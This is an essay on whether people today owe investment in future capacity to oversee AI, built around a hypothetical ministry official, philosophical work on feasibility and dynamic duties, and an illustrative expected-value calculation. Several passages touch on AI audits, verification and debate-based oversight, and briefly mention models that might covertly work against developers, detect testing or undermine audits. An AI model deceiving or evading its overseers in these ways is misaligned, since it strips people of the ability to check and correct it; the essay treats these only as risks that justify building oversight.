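# Do people today owe investment in the future capacity to oversee AI?

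## What is being asked, and of whom

Overseeing AI means checking what AI systems and their developers do, and correcting them when something is wrong. Much of that work needs preparation, because somebody first has to train the people, invent the methods and win the right to look inside a company. The question is whether people alive today have a moral duty to prepare to oversee systems that nobody has built yet. The question is hard because the same money and skilled people could be reducing harm now.

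A hypothetical ministry official has the budget for only one of two projects, and neither would work with half the money. She can buy a safeguard for AI systems already in wide use, such as a filter that stops chatbots from giving false medical advice, and fewer people will be harmed this year. Or she can pay to train auditors and develop verification methods for systems that do not exist yet. The auditors may make nobody safer while she is in office, and may never make anyone safer if the systems that arrive are nothing like the ones they trained for. Does she do something wrong if she buys the filter? If she trains the auditors, does she wrong the patients who keep getting bad advice?

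### What she would be paying for

Verification means establishing that a party has kept a rule or agreement about AI without taking its word for it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one scheme in which a developer declares which jobs its chips ran. Inspectors then check the declaration by rerunning parts of those jobs on separate chips that both sides trust. Power meters in the data centre give an estimate of the total computing done. If the declared jobs account for less than that total, the chips ran something the developer didn't declare. The scheme still has unsolved technical problems. Inspecting data centres in person is already feasible, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes a great deal of labour, which is one reason the official might want more trained people.

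In an audit, someone independent of the developer examines its systems and practices against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that auditors of the most capable systems need deep and secure access to non-public information. In autumn 2026, OpenAI agreed to something close to this, letting four outside organisations work with its internal models, code and data. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The arrangement falls short of a full audit because there is no common standard. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators still work without a uniform set of rules.

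Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers judge the work of more capable AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two older definitions that focus on different difficulties. Amodei and colleagues (2016) were concerned with making good use of scarce human attention, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) were concerned with systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Training more auditors helps with scarce attention but helps much less when the systems are more skilled than the auditors, which is why researchers look for methods as well as staff.

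*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests one such method on abstract grid puzzles. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which solves about 60 per cent of the puzzles alone, proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic then agreed or objected. Opus 4.5, which solves about 29 per cent, judged whether the solution was right, and the researchers marked its judgments against the answer key. It judged better with a critic than when it heard only the proposer, but this was true in only three of the five model pairings tested. No leading AI company is documented as using such protocols in production.

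### Being able to check, and being safer

Oversight capacity is the people, methods, institutions, access rights and equipment that let someone check and correct AI systems. A present safety gain is a reduction in harm from systems that exist now. Capacity can exist without such a gain. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. The safety gain came from the fixes. Without them, users would have been no safer, even though the institutes would have had the same capacity.

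Verification can also show that a rule is being kept without showing that the rule makes anyone safer. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where no comparable method can detect harmful outcomes before they happen. But the detector didn't do that either. It showed inspectors which missile they were looking at, not whether banning SS-20s made anyone safer. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposals have the same limitation, since proof that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing doesn't establish that the cap protects anybody.

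In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. A trained inspector would have noticed the fault, but hardly anyone inspected boilers regularly at the time. More than twenty entrepreneurs then founded an inspection association, which grew into the TÜV, Germany's system of independent safety inspection. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use this case to argue that AI should have inspectors before its first disaster. The official's case is harder than the boiler case in one respect, because the boilers already existed and inspectors could have started work immediately.

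Building capacity for future oversight can also bring benefits now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers measures such as video inspection of data centres, which would help enforce today's export rules while testing techniques that later international agreements might need. A company that expects outside auditors may also fix problems before they arrive. An official's decision is harder when the capacity would be useful only in the future, if at all.

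### Who might owe it

Individual researchers can choose to study verification instead of something that pays better or gets more citations. The title of the position paper on arms control states that researchers "must" do this. But they can't get access to a company's training runs on their own.

AI companies can give outside overseers access, since they hold the models and the records. In September 2026, executives of six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, and NPR reports that the document signalled that there would be no government regulation for now.

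Governments could make such access compulsory, and their technical institutes already test models. Brundage and colleagues also want policymakers to set up an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation, modelled on the American body that supervises the auditors of company accounts.

Those being asked also include funders, such as philanthropists, investors, insurers and public bodies that give research grants. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits, had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026 towards a target of $13 million for a staff of 14. Some of the money came from employees of leading AI companies, as The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* notes. The source of funding also matters for auditors' independence. Koivula and Tlaie point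 to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud. If only the companies under audit are willing to pay for AI auditors, the auditors may not be much of a check on them.

The official belongs to a government but acts here as a funder, and real people often hold two of these roles at once. Proposals for building capacity tend to address all the groups together. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, grade audits by four levels of assurance, the top two of which are not currently feasible. They say that philanthropists, governments and AI companies "should invest" in research to make those two levels feasible. That "should" could be advice about a good use of money, or it could mean that those who don't invest are doing wrong.

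### Duties, and what people can do

Moral philosophers separate what is good to do from what one has to do. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others does something admirable, but nobody can blame the soldier beside him who didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) uses that example to illustrate acts that go beyond duty. Failing to repay a loan, however, is wrong. If building oversight capacity is like the soldier's act, though it demands far less, the official may buy her filter without doing wrong, and whoever does train auditors deserves thanks. If it is like repaying a loan, she needs a justification for not doing it.

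Duties also differ in how much choice they leave. The duty never to make a promise one doesn't intend to keep leaves none. Others, which Kant called imperfect duties, require something "sometimes and to some extent", in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy*. His standard example is helping other people. Nobody has to help everyone on every occasion, but a person who makes it her policy never to help has broken the duty. Imperfect duties are just as binding as strict ones and differ only in how much choice a person has in fulfilling them.

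Kant's readers dispute how much room that leaves. On the rigorist reading, a person may never pass up a chance to help others in order to pursue a non-moral interest of her own. On the latitudinal reading, which Galvin defends in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, she sometimes may. The dispute matters for a researcher who would simply enjoy another subject more, but hardly for the official, who would forgo training auditors in order to protect patients.

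Kant argued that people have a duty to develop their talents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument roughly as follows. Everyone wills her own happiness, which depends on developed talents, both her own and other people's. Nobody can play the piano, for example, unless somebody has learned to make pianos. A rational person who wills an end also wills the necessary means available to her. So nobody can rationally will a world in which no one ever develops any talent, and a policy of developing none of one's own is therefore forbidden. The argument doesn't establish a duty to develop every talent, and Kant counted the duty as one owed to oneself, whereas the official's auditors would work for other people. But it is a precedent in ethics for a duty to develop an ability without a fixed occasion for using it.

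The last principle is that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers also usually credit to Kant. It means that a person who cannot do something has no duty to do it. The principle doesn't apply to ideals, since a world without war is worth wanting whether or not anyone knows how to get there. In *Justice and Feasibility*, the political philosopher Pablo Gilabert (2017) defines "can" more precisely. An agent has the power to bring about an outcome, in given circumstances, if and only if the outcome would occur if the agent tried, and the agent is able to try. Strikers could not give every worker in the country a wage above the national average however hard they tried, so nobody can owe that. Because the definition refers to a particular agent and set of circumstances, what can be done may differ from one person to another and from one year to the next. For example, a government may be able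 to demand a company's records when a lone researcher is not.

In the official's case, the outcome in the definition is effective oversight of an AI system more capable than any that exists, and the circumstances are today's. She would fail if she tried, because there is no such system yet. So she has no duty to oversee it. If she and everyone in her position buy the filter and the system arrives some years later, her successor will have no auditors who understand it and no methods that work on it, and he won't be able to produce either at short notice. He cannot oversee the system, so he has no duty to do so either. The system then runs unchecked, although no one at either time failed to do what they ought to have done.

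Nobody disputes that the official could have trained the auditors, but this does not explain why she had to. Training auditors has little value in itself, so a duty to train them must rest on something else. The natural candidate is the duty to oversee the system, but that duty does not hold today and will hold later only if somebody builds the capacity first. It would be odd if she owed it to anyone to give her successor a duty he would otherwise escape. Gilabert calls duties to change what an agent will be able to do "dynamic duties", but he developed the idea for questions of justice, and applying it to AI oversight needs its own defence. Some systems may also remain impossible to oversee. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that common approaches to scalable oversight might not work on superhuman systems at all.

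One view is that anyone who can build the capacity to oversee AI already has a duty to do so, even though nobody can be sure that it will work or be needed. A narrower view places the duty on the people who create the risk by building AI systems and on those whose job is to protect the public from it. Others hold that people whom AI harms today have first claim on the money, ahead of preparation for later systems. Still others hold that people now owe restraint, because nobody should build a system that nobody can oversee.

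## Duties to act and duties to become able to act

The official and her successor can each truthfully say that overseeing the new system was never within their power. Gilabert wants to close this kind of gap, though he writes about social justice and doesn't discuss AI. He is especially concerned with ambitious ideals, such as a society in which everyone has equal access to what they need for a flourishing life. Critics call such ideals unrealistic. Gilabert would keep them and ask what people could do now to make them achievable later, rather than ask for less or insist that what justice demands doesn't depend on what anyone is able to do. He had developed parts of this approach in earlier work on global poverty.

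### What an agent can bring about

For Gilabert, "feasible" always means feasible for someone in some circumstances. An agent can fail to decide to act, fail to act on the decision, or act without success. In Gilabert's example, Pedro could easily brush away a spider that is about to attack his friend if he decided to, but his arachnophobia keeps him from deciding to, so he should call someone else. Oversight can also fail at the decision stage. Good inspection methods make no difference if a minister is too frightened of a large company to order an inspection.

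Gilabert calls an obstacle a hard constraint if it makes an outcome impossible, as a law of logic or nature can. Soft constraints only make success less likely, and they can change over time. For example, union organisers will recruit more workers in a country with a strong tradition of solidarity than in one where competitive individualism is rampant, but high membership is possible in both. So feasibility can mean either whether an outcome is possible, which depends on hard constraints, or how likely it is if the agent tries. For the official, the shortage of trained auditors and a company's reluctance to open its records are soft constraints. Nobody knows whether there is also a hard constraint on overseeing systems far more capable than their overseers.

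The yes-or-no test in Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* counts many actions as feasible because it requires only that an action be compatible with every hard constraint. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, points out that with extraordinary luck she might repair the heart of a guest who had a heart attack in her house, but that doing so still isn't feasible for her. She would call an action feasible only if someone who tried it would be likely enough to succeed. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, defends the original test by reading it as a test of what people can do intentionally, which usually takes skill. Someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it today, but she may be able to after a course of study.

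The ministry is much like the person who knows no Portuguese. An untrained inspector might find a dangerous flaw in an AI system by luck, but a ministry that relies on luck isn't overseeing anything. It is less clear whether a lack of know-how makes an outcome infeasible for now or only very unlikely, and Silva leaves that open, but training can remove the obstacle in either case.

Degrees of feasibility matter when people have to choose. Very poor strikers might get a raise of either 20 per cent or 10 per cent, but if the larger raise is unlikely, they have good reason to ask for the smaller one. Gilabert therefore advises against setting a probability threshold for feasibility, because two options above it would then look equally good. He also thinks that a duty can survive very bad odds. Suppose a psychopath threatens to kill a man's son unless the man draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled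 deck on his first try. The father will almost certainly fail, but he still has to draw a card. Likewise, the official can't excuse herself simply by saying that the auditors will probably fail. Her case differs from the father's, however, because she would give up a filter that would protect patients, while he loses nothing by drawing.

A further difficulty arises when the agent is a large group. Stemplowska imagines everyone on the planet who is able to do so touching their own nose next Tuesday. If everyone tried, nearly everyone would succeed, so a test based on what would happen if people tried has to count this as highly feasible. It would even count as more feasible than a football team carrying out a plan to score a goal, which depends on skill and luck. That seems wrong, because nobody could get the whole planet to try. The same mistake is easy to make about AI. If all the developers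 opened their records tomorrow, outside checks would be much easier, but "we" can have those checks only if someone is able to get the developers to open their records.

### Gilabert's diagram

Gilabert separates two questions about any outcome: whether people ought to bring it about if they can, and whether they ought to bring it about given what they can do now. Someone might think, for instance, that the fairest economy would top up the wages of less talented workers, and also that no government can introduce such a scheme at present. The second judgement doesn't cancel the first. Keeping the first in mind helps people rank the options they have and gives them a reason to look for steps that would make the better outcome possible.

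Gilabert distinguishes standard duties, which are duties to bring about or prevent something in present circumstances, from dynamic duties, which are duties to change what one is able to bring about or prevent. Dynamic duties sometimes require an agent to become less able to do something, as with nuclear disarmament. On his definition, an agent has power over an outcome to the extent that she can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. She has dynamic power to the extent that she can, in her present circumstances, voluntarily determine whether they change into others in which she has more or less power over that outcome. For example, someone who can enrol in a Portuguese course has dynamic power over her ability to speak Portuguese. Gilabert's historical example is workers who campaigned for the vote when they didn't have it, and then used it to press for minimum pay, limits on working hours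 and safer workplaces.

In the diagram, an agent starts at P, the status quo, and can move directly only to Q or S. S is better than Q. R is better than both, but the agent can reach it only through Q.

P → S

P → Q → R

Q is worse than S while it lasts, so anyone who compares only the next steps will choose S, but someone who also considers where each step leads may choose Q. Gilabert illustrates this with Celeste, the leader of a progressive party, who can join an alliance with a less progressive party before the coming election. The alliance would win and pass some decent reforms, but the other party would dominate it and deeper reform would become very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If she stays out, her party gets nothing this time, but it can keep growing, and by the next election it could lead its own alliance and do much more.

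The official starts at P, a ministry with no auditors for advanced systems and no methods that would work on them. Buying the filter leads to S, where fewer patients get bad advice this year. Paying for training leads to Q, where the ministry has auditors in training but patients are no better off. R is effective oversight of a more capable system once it exists. She should buy the filter if she counts only this year's results, but training the auditors may be the better choice if she also counts what each purchase makes possible.

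The official's choice differs from Gilabert's diagram in two ways. Gilabert stipulates that there is no way from S to R, but an official who buys the filter this year could ask for money for auditors next year. Her choice resembles the diagram only if waiting would put R out of reach, for example because auditors take longer to train than the system takes to arrive. If she has time to do both in turn, she should probably help the patients first. Gilabert also stipulates that R can be reached from Q, but the auditors may turn out to be useless, in which case Q may not lead to R.

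Gilabert's definition also raises the question of who the agent is, because it concerns an agent's power over her own later power, and the official will have retired by the time anyone needs the auditors. Lawford-Smith (2010), in *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories*, observes that moral philosophers usually ask which action a particular person should choose now, while political philosophers ask which outcomes individuals or groups could bring about over a long period. The official's problem involves both questions. The definition fits best if the agent is the ministry, which will still exist when the system arrives, and the official is the person who decides for it this year. It fits a lone researcher much less well, because most of the power she creates will belong to other people.

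### Choosing between the paths

Gilabert doesn't know whether there is an exact procedure for deciding when a detour through Q is worth it, but he offers four pieces of advice, beginning with some rules from decision theory. Where people can estimate probabilities, they should compare paths by expected value, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. They should also count the moral costs along the way. Taking one step back to take two forward sometimes sacrifices some people's rights to benefit others, which Gilabert thinks is sometimes unacceptable. Q may also lead to a catastrophe that nobody would have risked by choosing S, or it may perpetuate itself instead of giving way to R, as an audit office could if it survived for decades by checking paperwork.

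Where nobody can estimate probabilities, other rules may be appropriate. If the stakes are low, people can gamble on the option with the best possible outcome. If they are extremely high, it may be right to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. Maximin may well favour the filter over the auditors. If the official buys the filter, the worst outcome is that a dangerous system arrives and nobody can oversee it. If she trains the auditors, the worst outcome is worse, because their methods could fail when the dangerous system arrives and patients would also have been getting bad advice in the meantime. Training auditors might make the disaster less likely, but maximin ignores how likely outcomes are, so the case for the auditors needs at least a rough judgement about probabilities.

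Gilabert argues that ignorance is itself a soft constraint, which people may have a dynamic duty to overcome. He cites research on how communities manage shared resources without exhausting them, and history and social science that helped shape the welfare state. If the official can't tell whether audit methods will carry over to more capable systems, she may owe some effort to find out before she owes anyone a full training programme. Finding out might cost much less, and she would have a reason to do it even if it showed that the programme is a waste of money.

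He also recommends paying attention to crises, because people whose own interests are threatened are more willing to consider deep changes. During an economic crisis, for example, they may take a greater interest in duties of solidarity. The brewery explosion of 1865 seems to have had this effect on the German entrepreneurs who founded the boiler inspectorate. Training inspectors takes time, even when a crisis has made people willing to have inspections, so the official has some reason to start early even if nobody will give her auditors any authority until something goes wrong.

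The last piece of advice is to build institutions in which the people affected can argue and decide together as equals. Gilabert thinks painful choices are less troubling when those who make them have to live with the consequences. The official could ask the patients whether they would accept another year of bad advice to get better oversight later. She can't ask everyone who would be exposed to the later system, because some of them haven't been born.

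### Limited resources

Silva reports several objections from David Wiens, a political philosopher with his own theory of feasibility. One is that it is a mistake to distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. The world has only so much money, technology and motivation, and only so many ways to get more. Whatever people use for one goal they can't use for another. Two outcomes may each be achievable alone but not together, and on Wiens's view a theory shouldn't then call them both feasible.

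Silva answers that some limits on resources are hard and others are soft, and that the hard ones don't make the soft ones any harder. Other rich countries have better and cheaper health care than the United States, so a lack of resources can't be what prevents reform there. The obstacles are political culture and vested interests, which persuasion and bargaining could change. Resources also belong to particular agents. A group of volunteers with day jobs would need years of campaigning to get a health care bill passed, while a senator can make it more likely to pass just by voting for it.

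Silva also thinks Wiens's test would give strange results in ordinary life. It would imply that a person can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday only if he could also make every other dish and drink he likes on the same day. It is more natural to ask first whether he can bake the cake and later, when he has to decide what to cook, which dishes he can make together.

That seems right about the word "feasible", but it doesn't answer Wiens's point. The filter and the auditors are each feasible, but the official can't afford both, so anyone who thinks she has a duty to train the auditors has to show why they should come before the filter. Silva's remark about agents helps more, because a task that may take an AI company almost no effort, such as opening its records, can be far beyond a researcher's power.

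### Is it only a duty to take the means?

According to Silva, Wiens also objects that it makes no sense to call an outcome infeasible now but feasible later. If some series of steps would lead to it, then it is feasible now, by a long and complicated route.

Silva offers same-sex marriage in the United States as a counterexample. Support among Americans rose from 12.6 per cent in 1988 to 54.9 per cent in 2014, and the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. Many people changed their minds, but part of the shift came from younger generations replacing older ones. In 2017, 73 per cent of millennials were in favour, compared with 41 per cent of those born between 1928 and 1945. Silva concludes that legalisation was not highly feasible in the 1980s by any series of steps, and became so only later.

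This doesn't quite meet the objection. In 1988, legalisation that year had almost no chance, but Wiens can say that legalisation by 2015 had a better one, and that the two claims concern different outcomes. The example also depends on older people dying and younger people growing up, which nobody brought about. It shows that feasibility changes over time, but a dynamic duty also needs an agent who can make the change happen.

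Gilabert concedes much more to the objection than Silva does. In a note he grants that it is equally natural to say that an agent can already do something later, provided she first does something else, and to say that she acquires a new ability by doing the first thing. He calls the contrast "merely terminological" and prefers to talk about new abilities because empowerment is his subject. *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, by Nicholas Southwood and Wiens, gives a version of the first description that specifies times. On this principle, if an agent can today make it feasible for herself to achieve something at a later date, then achieving it at that later date is feasible for her today. Southwood and Wiens find the principle appealing but don't insist on it. It doesn't imply that she can achieve the thing today.

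On this reading, a dynamic duty is just a duty to take the means to a distant end. The puzzle about the official and her successor is then easy to solve, because it arose from leaving out the dates. The ministry cannot oversee the system this year, but perhaps it can do something this year that leads to its overseeing the system in ten years, and that is all "ought" implies "can" requires. Similarly, a person who burns her passport can still be criticized for missing her flight, even though she had no passport on the day.

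But neither way of talking explains why the official should train the auditors. Gilabert finds the reason in principles of justice, which he thinks hold whether or not anyone can satisfy them yet. The official needs a similar principle, perhaps that people shouldn't have to live with powerful systems that nobody can check or correct. Such a principle also removes the oddity of her owing it to someone to give her successor a duty. She would be training the auditors for the sake of the people such systems might harm, and her successor's duty would be a by-product.

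What remains of the distinction is fairly modest, but it still helps us identify who failed, and at what, when something goes wrong. Southwood and Wiens imagine someone who earns too little to give 1,000 dollars a month to Oxfam, and who therefore has no duty to give it. She may still have a dynamic duty to find a better-paid job and then give the money. If she never gets the job, she has broken the dynamic duty, but not a duty to give 1,000 dollars a month, because she never had one. Similarly, if the official should have trained auditors and didn't, that was the failure, and it would be unfair to blame her successor for failing to oversee the system.

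The Oxfam example also shows a disagreement about when the duty is complete. Southwood and Wiens's version requires changing the circumstances and then achieving the outcome, while Gilabert's definition requires only the change. Under Gilabert's definition, the ministry fulfils the dynamic duty once it has auditors who could do the job, even if the dangerous system never arrives, whereas under Southwood and Wiens's version it would breach the duty if it trained auditors and then never used them.

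A duty to take the means requires a definite end, and the official can't describe the system her auditors will face. Dynamic duties don't seem to avoid this problem, because Gilabert's definition of dynamic power also includes a particular outcome. If she wants to justify a general ability that might be useful for many purposes, Kant's argument about developing talents is closer to what she needs.

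### How far ahead anyone can see

Even if the idea is coherent, people may know too little about the future to use it. Silva attributes this objection to Wiens and to the political philosopher David Miller. Someone who takes the first step towards justice today cannot tell whether her descendants will take the others. Long-term predictions are hard to make, especially about major changes to the status quo. Wiens concludes in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (2015) that adopting political ideals as long-term goals can't be expected to lead people to the best results they could achieve. He recommends that philosophers study actual social failures instead.

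Silva replies that "long term" can mean ten years or 140, and that people can sometimes make reasonable judgements over a few decades. They can also design institutions that need less foresight. Silva's example is a "sunrise" law, which legislators pass now but which takes effect many years later. A law against advertising meat would have little chance of passing today. If it were instead a US constitutional amendment that took effect in fifty years, the meat industry might fight it less, and later politicians would find it very hard to repeal. This might not work well in Britain, where a simple majority in the House of Commons can change any law. Silva concedes that nobody can assess the feasibility of anything 500 years ahead, and adds that this ignorance does not entitle anyone to assume that such distant goals are feasible.

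Some oversight capacity could work like a sunrise law. A parliament could decide now to give auditors access to any system above a certain level of capability, without knowing who will build it or when. But someone also has to make audit methods work on a particular kind of system, and setting a date doesn't do that. If a system arriving in five years works in ways nobody has seen before, it may be harder to prepare for than a law that takes effect in fifty. Silva's warning about distant goals applies to such a system too. The official can't defend the training programme by saying that nobody has proved it will fail.

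### When the goal may be out of reach

Southwood and Wiens ask what people owe when they know they will fail. In their example, a repressive regime is going to stone a woman to death in twelve hours, and nothing anyone does can save her. Many people would feel that they still mustn't give up on her. But if "ought" implies "can", nobody has a duty to save her. Southwood and Wiens try to explain the feeling by looking at duties to pursue an outcome rather than achieve it. They consider four existing kinds, including dynamic duties.

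A duty to try is inadequate. On their account, people who try to achieve something intend at least to give themselves some chance of achieving it, and that intention is irrational when they know they have no chance. A duty to approximate the goal is also inadequate. A driver who does 65 kilometres an hour in a 60 zone comes close to keeping the limit, but nothing short of saving the woman comes close to saving her. Someone who settles for an approximation may also have abandoned the original goal, as the official might if she improved the checks on today's chatbots and stopped thinking about later systems.

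People can also have a duty to do their part in a joint effort, as a violinist does in a performance of Beethoven's Ninth. But doing one's part is often pointless when others won't do theirs, like mixing paint for a colleague who has gone home. It can even be dangerous, as when a surgeon cuts into a patient although the colleague who was supposed to stitch the wound is away. It would likewise be pointless for the official to train auditors if every company then refused to let them in.

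Dynamic duties avoid these problems. It is rational to intend to make something possible that isn't possible yet, and a person who is working on that hasn't given up or settled for something else. She can also try to get others to cooperate, so the official's dynamic duty, if she has one, might include pressing for a law on access as well as paying for training. But Southwood and Wiens find that dynamic duties fail in the case they care about most. The woman's situation is hopeless because nobody can save her now or change the circumstances so that saving her becomes possible. Since no Q leads to R in her case, nobody has a dynamic duty to go to Q.

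They propose a fifth kind, a duty to devote oneself to the outcome. People devote themselves to saving the woman if they value her rescue and therefore do things that would help under better conditions, such as protesting and lobbying governments. They can owe her this because it honours her status as a person. The argument doesn't work when the reason for acting is to bring about more of something. If ending factory farming were hopeless, people who want less animal suffering could properly respond by getting rid of the worst practices, and would have no duty to keep trying to end factory farming.

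Southwood and Wiens call a cause hopeless only when people know that they are certain to fail, and nobody knows that about overseeing future AI. If researchers showed that overseeing some kind of system was impossible, and that no preparation could change that, the official's dynamic duty towards it would lapse. She would probably not acquire a duty of devotion in its place, since the main reason to oversee AI is to prevent harm, and she could do that in other ways. Exposing people to systems that nobody can check might be disrespectful, and might call for a response even when oversight is hopeless, but Southwood and Wiens allow that duties of devotion can be outweighed. If people could reduce racial discrimination only by giving up on eradicating it, they ought to reduce it, though they would have reason to regret the discrimination that remained. So an official who can fund only one project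 and has no hope of overseeing the later system should buy the filter.

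## The view that capacity is owed despite uncertainty

Nobody has shown that overseeing more capable systems is hopeless, so the official can't use that as an excuse. Her auditors have some chance of succeeding. On one view, that chance is enough to oblige her to train them, because training takes a long time.

Brundage and colleagues expect parts of their auditing plan to need years of investment before anyone can put them into practice. They also wrote, in January 2026, that AI systems seemed at least a few months away from being able to plan sophisticated ways of undermining an audit. Nobody knows how long that will take, but a ministry that waits for such systems before training auditors may be years late. The people who need those auditors will depend on others having trained them earlier.

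In many industries, rigorous outside checks came only after a disaster. Brundage and colleagues recount that medicines had to be approved before sale only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people. Starting late can work if the first accident is small enough to learn from, but Brundage and colleagues think the greatest AI risks call for more foresight. In aviation, though, industry leaders themselves pressed for the American safety law of 1926, because they thought aeroplanes would never reach their commercial potential without it. That early start was useful but incomplete, since standards rose a great deal after later accidents, such as a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

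The uncertainty remains. Gilabert replies that "uncertainty about the future is no reason to disregard it", and adds that leaving things as they are may also be an uncertain path. If the official buys the filter, she is betting that the system won't arrive soon, or that somebody else will be ready for it.

### What the official doesn't know

The training could turn out to be useless for several reasons. The system might never arrive, or might be harmless. The auditors' methods might not work on it. Even if they work, they might make no difference, because the company refuses to let the auditors in or a minister ignores their report.

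It helps to keep these uncertainties separate, because people today can do different things about each. They can do little about whether the AI system arrives, except watch for it. Research can give them some idea of whether the oversight methods work, and a law on access can make it more likely that somebody uses those methods.

She also has to estimate each chance assuming that the earlier ones have turned out in her favor. That means estimating how likely the methods are to work on the kind of system that creates the need, and how likely people are to use them once it has arrived. Methods that work on today's chatbots might fail on a system that can detect when somebody is testing it, and a company that turns auditors away today might welcome them after a scare.

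Suppose she assigns numbers, which are invented here only to show the method. The filter has a 90 per cent chance of averting 10 units of harm. The auditors would avert 200 units if the need arises (a 50 per cent chance), the methods then work (30 per cent) and someone then uses them (40 per cent).

Filter: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Auditors: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 200 = 12

Training the auditors is the better choice, even though they would avert nothing in 94 cases out of 100. If the official retires without seeing any benefit from training them, that doesn't prove she chose badly, just as a year without fires doesn't prove that a town wasted its money on a fire brigade.

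But the auditors' lead is small. The filter is worth more if the chance of use is below 0.3. It is also worth more if each of the three chances is 10 percent lower than she thought (0.45, 0.27 and 0.36), because the errors multiply and the auditors' value drops to about 8.7. If each is 10 percent higher, their value rises to about 16. Nobody can estimate these chances that precisely, and people who put present patients first may doubt that anyone should use such numbers at all.

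She might do better to find out more before she chooses. Suppose she could run a quick, perfectly reliable trial of whether the methods would work. If they would, she would train the auditors, who would now be worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 200 = 40. If not, she would buy the filter. Before the trial, this plan is worth 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 9 = 18.3, which is 6.3 more than her best choice today. By the same reasoning, learning for certain whether anyone would use the auditors would be worth 5.4, and learning whether the need will arise would be worth 4.5. No real trial is that reliable, but with these figures research on methods is a good place to start. Brundage and colleagues want early pilots of the most demanding kinds of audit, partly so that people can record what works and what doesn't.

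### Whether to wait

The official could also keep her money until she knows whether the need will arise. Assume that she can still buy the filter then, and that it will do as much good as it would today. If the need doesn't arise, she buys the filter, which contributes 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 to the value of waiting. If the need does arise, she can start training auditors late. Call the chance that they will be ready in time r. Late auditors are then worth r × 0.3 × 0.4 × 200, or 24r, and if that is less than 9 she can buy the filter instead. So waiting is worth

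0.5 × max(24r, 9) + 4.5

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers.

If late auditors are certain to be ready, r is 1 and waiting is worth 16.5, compared with 12 for training them now. If r is 0.5, waiting is worth only 10.5, so she should train them now. Waiting is better than training now only when r is more than 0.625. When r is below 0.375, she would buy the filter whether or not the need arose, so waiting would only delay the purchase.

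The value of r depends on how long training takes and how much warning she will have. Uncertainty about the need is a good reason to wait only if she can build capacity quickly once she knows it is needed. Waiting may be sensible for equipment that a supplier can deliver in a month, but not for auditors who take five years to train if she is likely to have two years' warning.

Most kinds of capacity have parts that take longer to build than others. A ministry can rent offices late, but it can't hire people with ten years' experience in a job unless the job has existed that long. Brundage and colleagues also think an oversight body with enforcement powers may take time to set up, because legislators in several countries would have to pass the laws. If there is a duty to prepare, it applies first to the parts that take longest.

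She can also pay to make the slow parts faster. As long as r is above 0.375, each increase of 0.1 in r adds 1.2 units to the value of waiting. Brundage and colleagues suggest extra training for graduate students, professors and other academics, who already have many of the skills that auditors need. An official who could call on a few hundred people with this training could wait more safely than one who had none, and they would have other work if they were never needed.

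The formula overstates the value of waiting in one respect, because it leaves out the bad advice patients would keep getting in the meantime. If the delay reduced the filter's value from 9 to 6, waiting would be better only when r was more than 0.75.

Next year's budget might pay for whichever project she leaves out this year. If she can count on that, she only has to decide which project would lose more value by waiting a year, not which is worth more overall. If a year's delay in helping the patients would lose 3 units of value, she should train the auditors first only if delaying their training would lose more than 3.

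### Keeping the choice open

Economists have studied what the official can gain by waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in work published the same year, asked when people should develop land if they can't undo the development. People who leave land wild can still build on it later, so if they are unsure how valuable the wilderness is and will know more later, they have an extra reason to leave it alone for now. Henry called this extra value of waiting "option value", and Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value". It doesn't depend on disliking risk, so even someone who cares only about the average result should count it.

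The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the official's case, this value is 4.5 units (16.5 minus 12) if late auditors are certain to be ready. The formula for waiting already includes it, so adding a bonus for keeping her options open would count it twice.

A ministry risks an irreversible loss whether it builds capacity early or waits. If it has auditors, it can decide later whether to use them, while a ministry without any may have lost that choice. But the OECD points out that spending on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, is also irreversible, and spending on auditors who can examine only one kind of AI system is similar. Option value therefore favours building early only if making up for lost time is harder than finding another use for the auditors. That is more likely if the ministry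 trains them in skills they can use on many systems.

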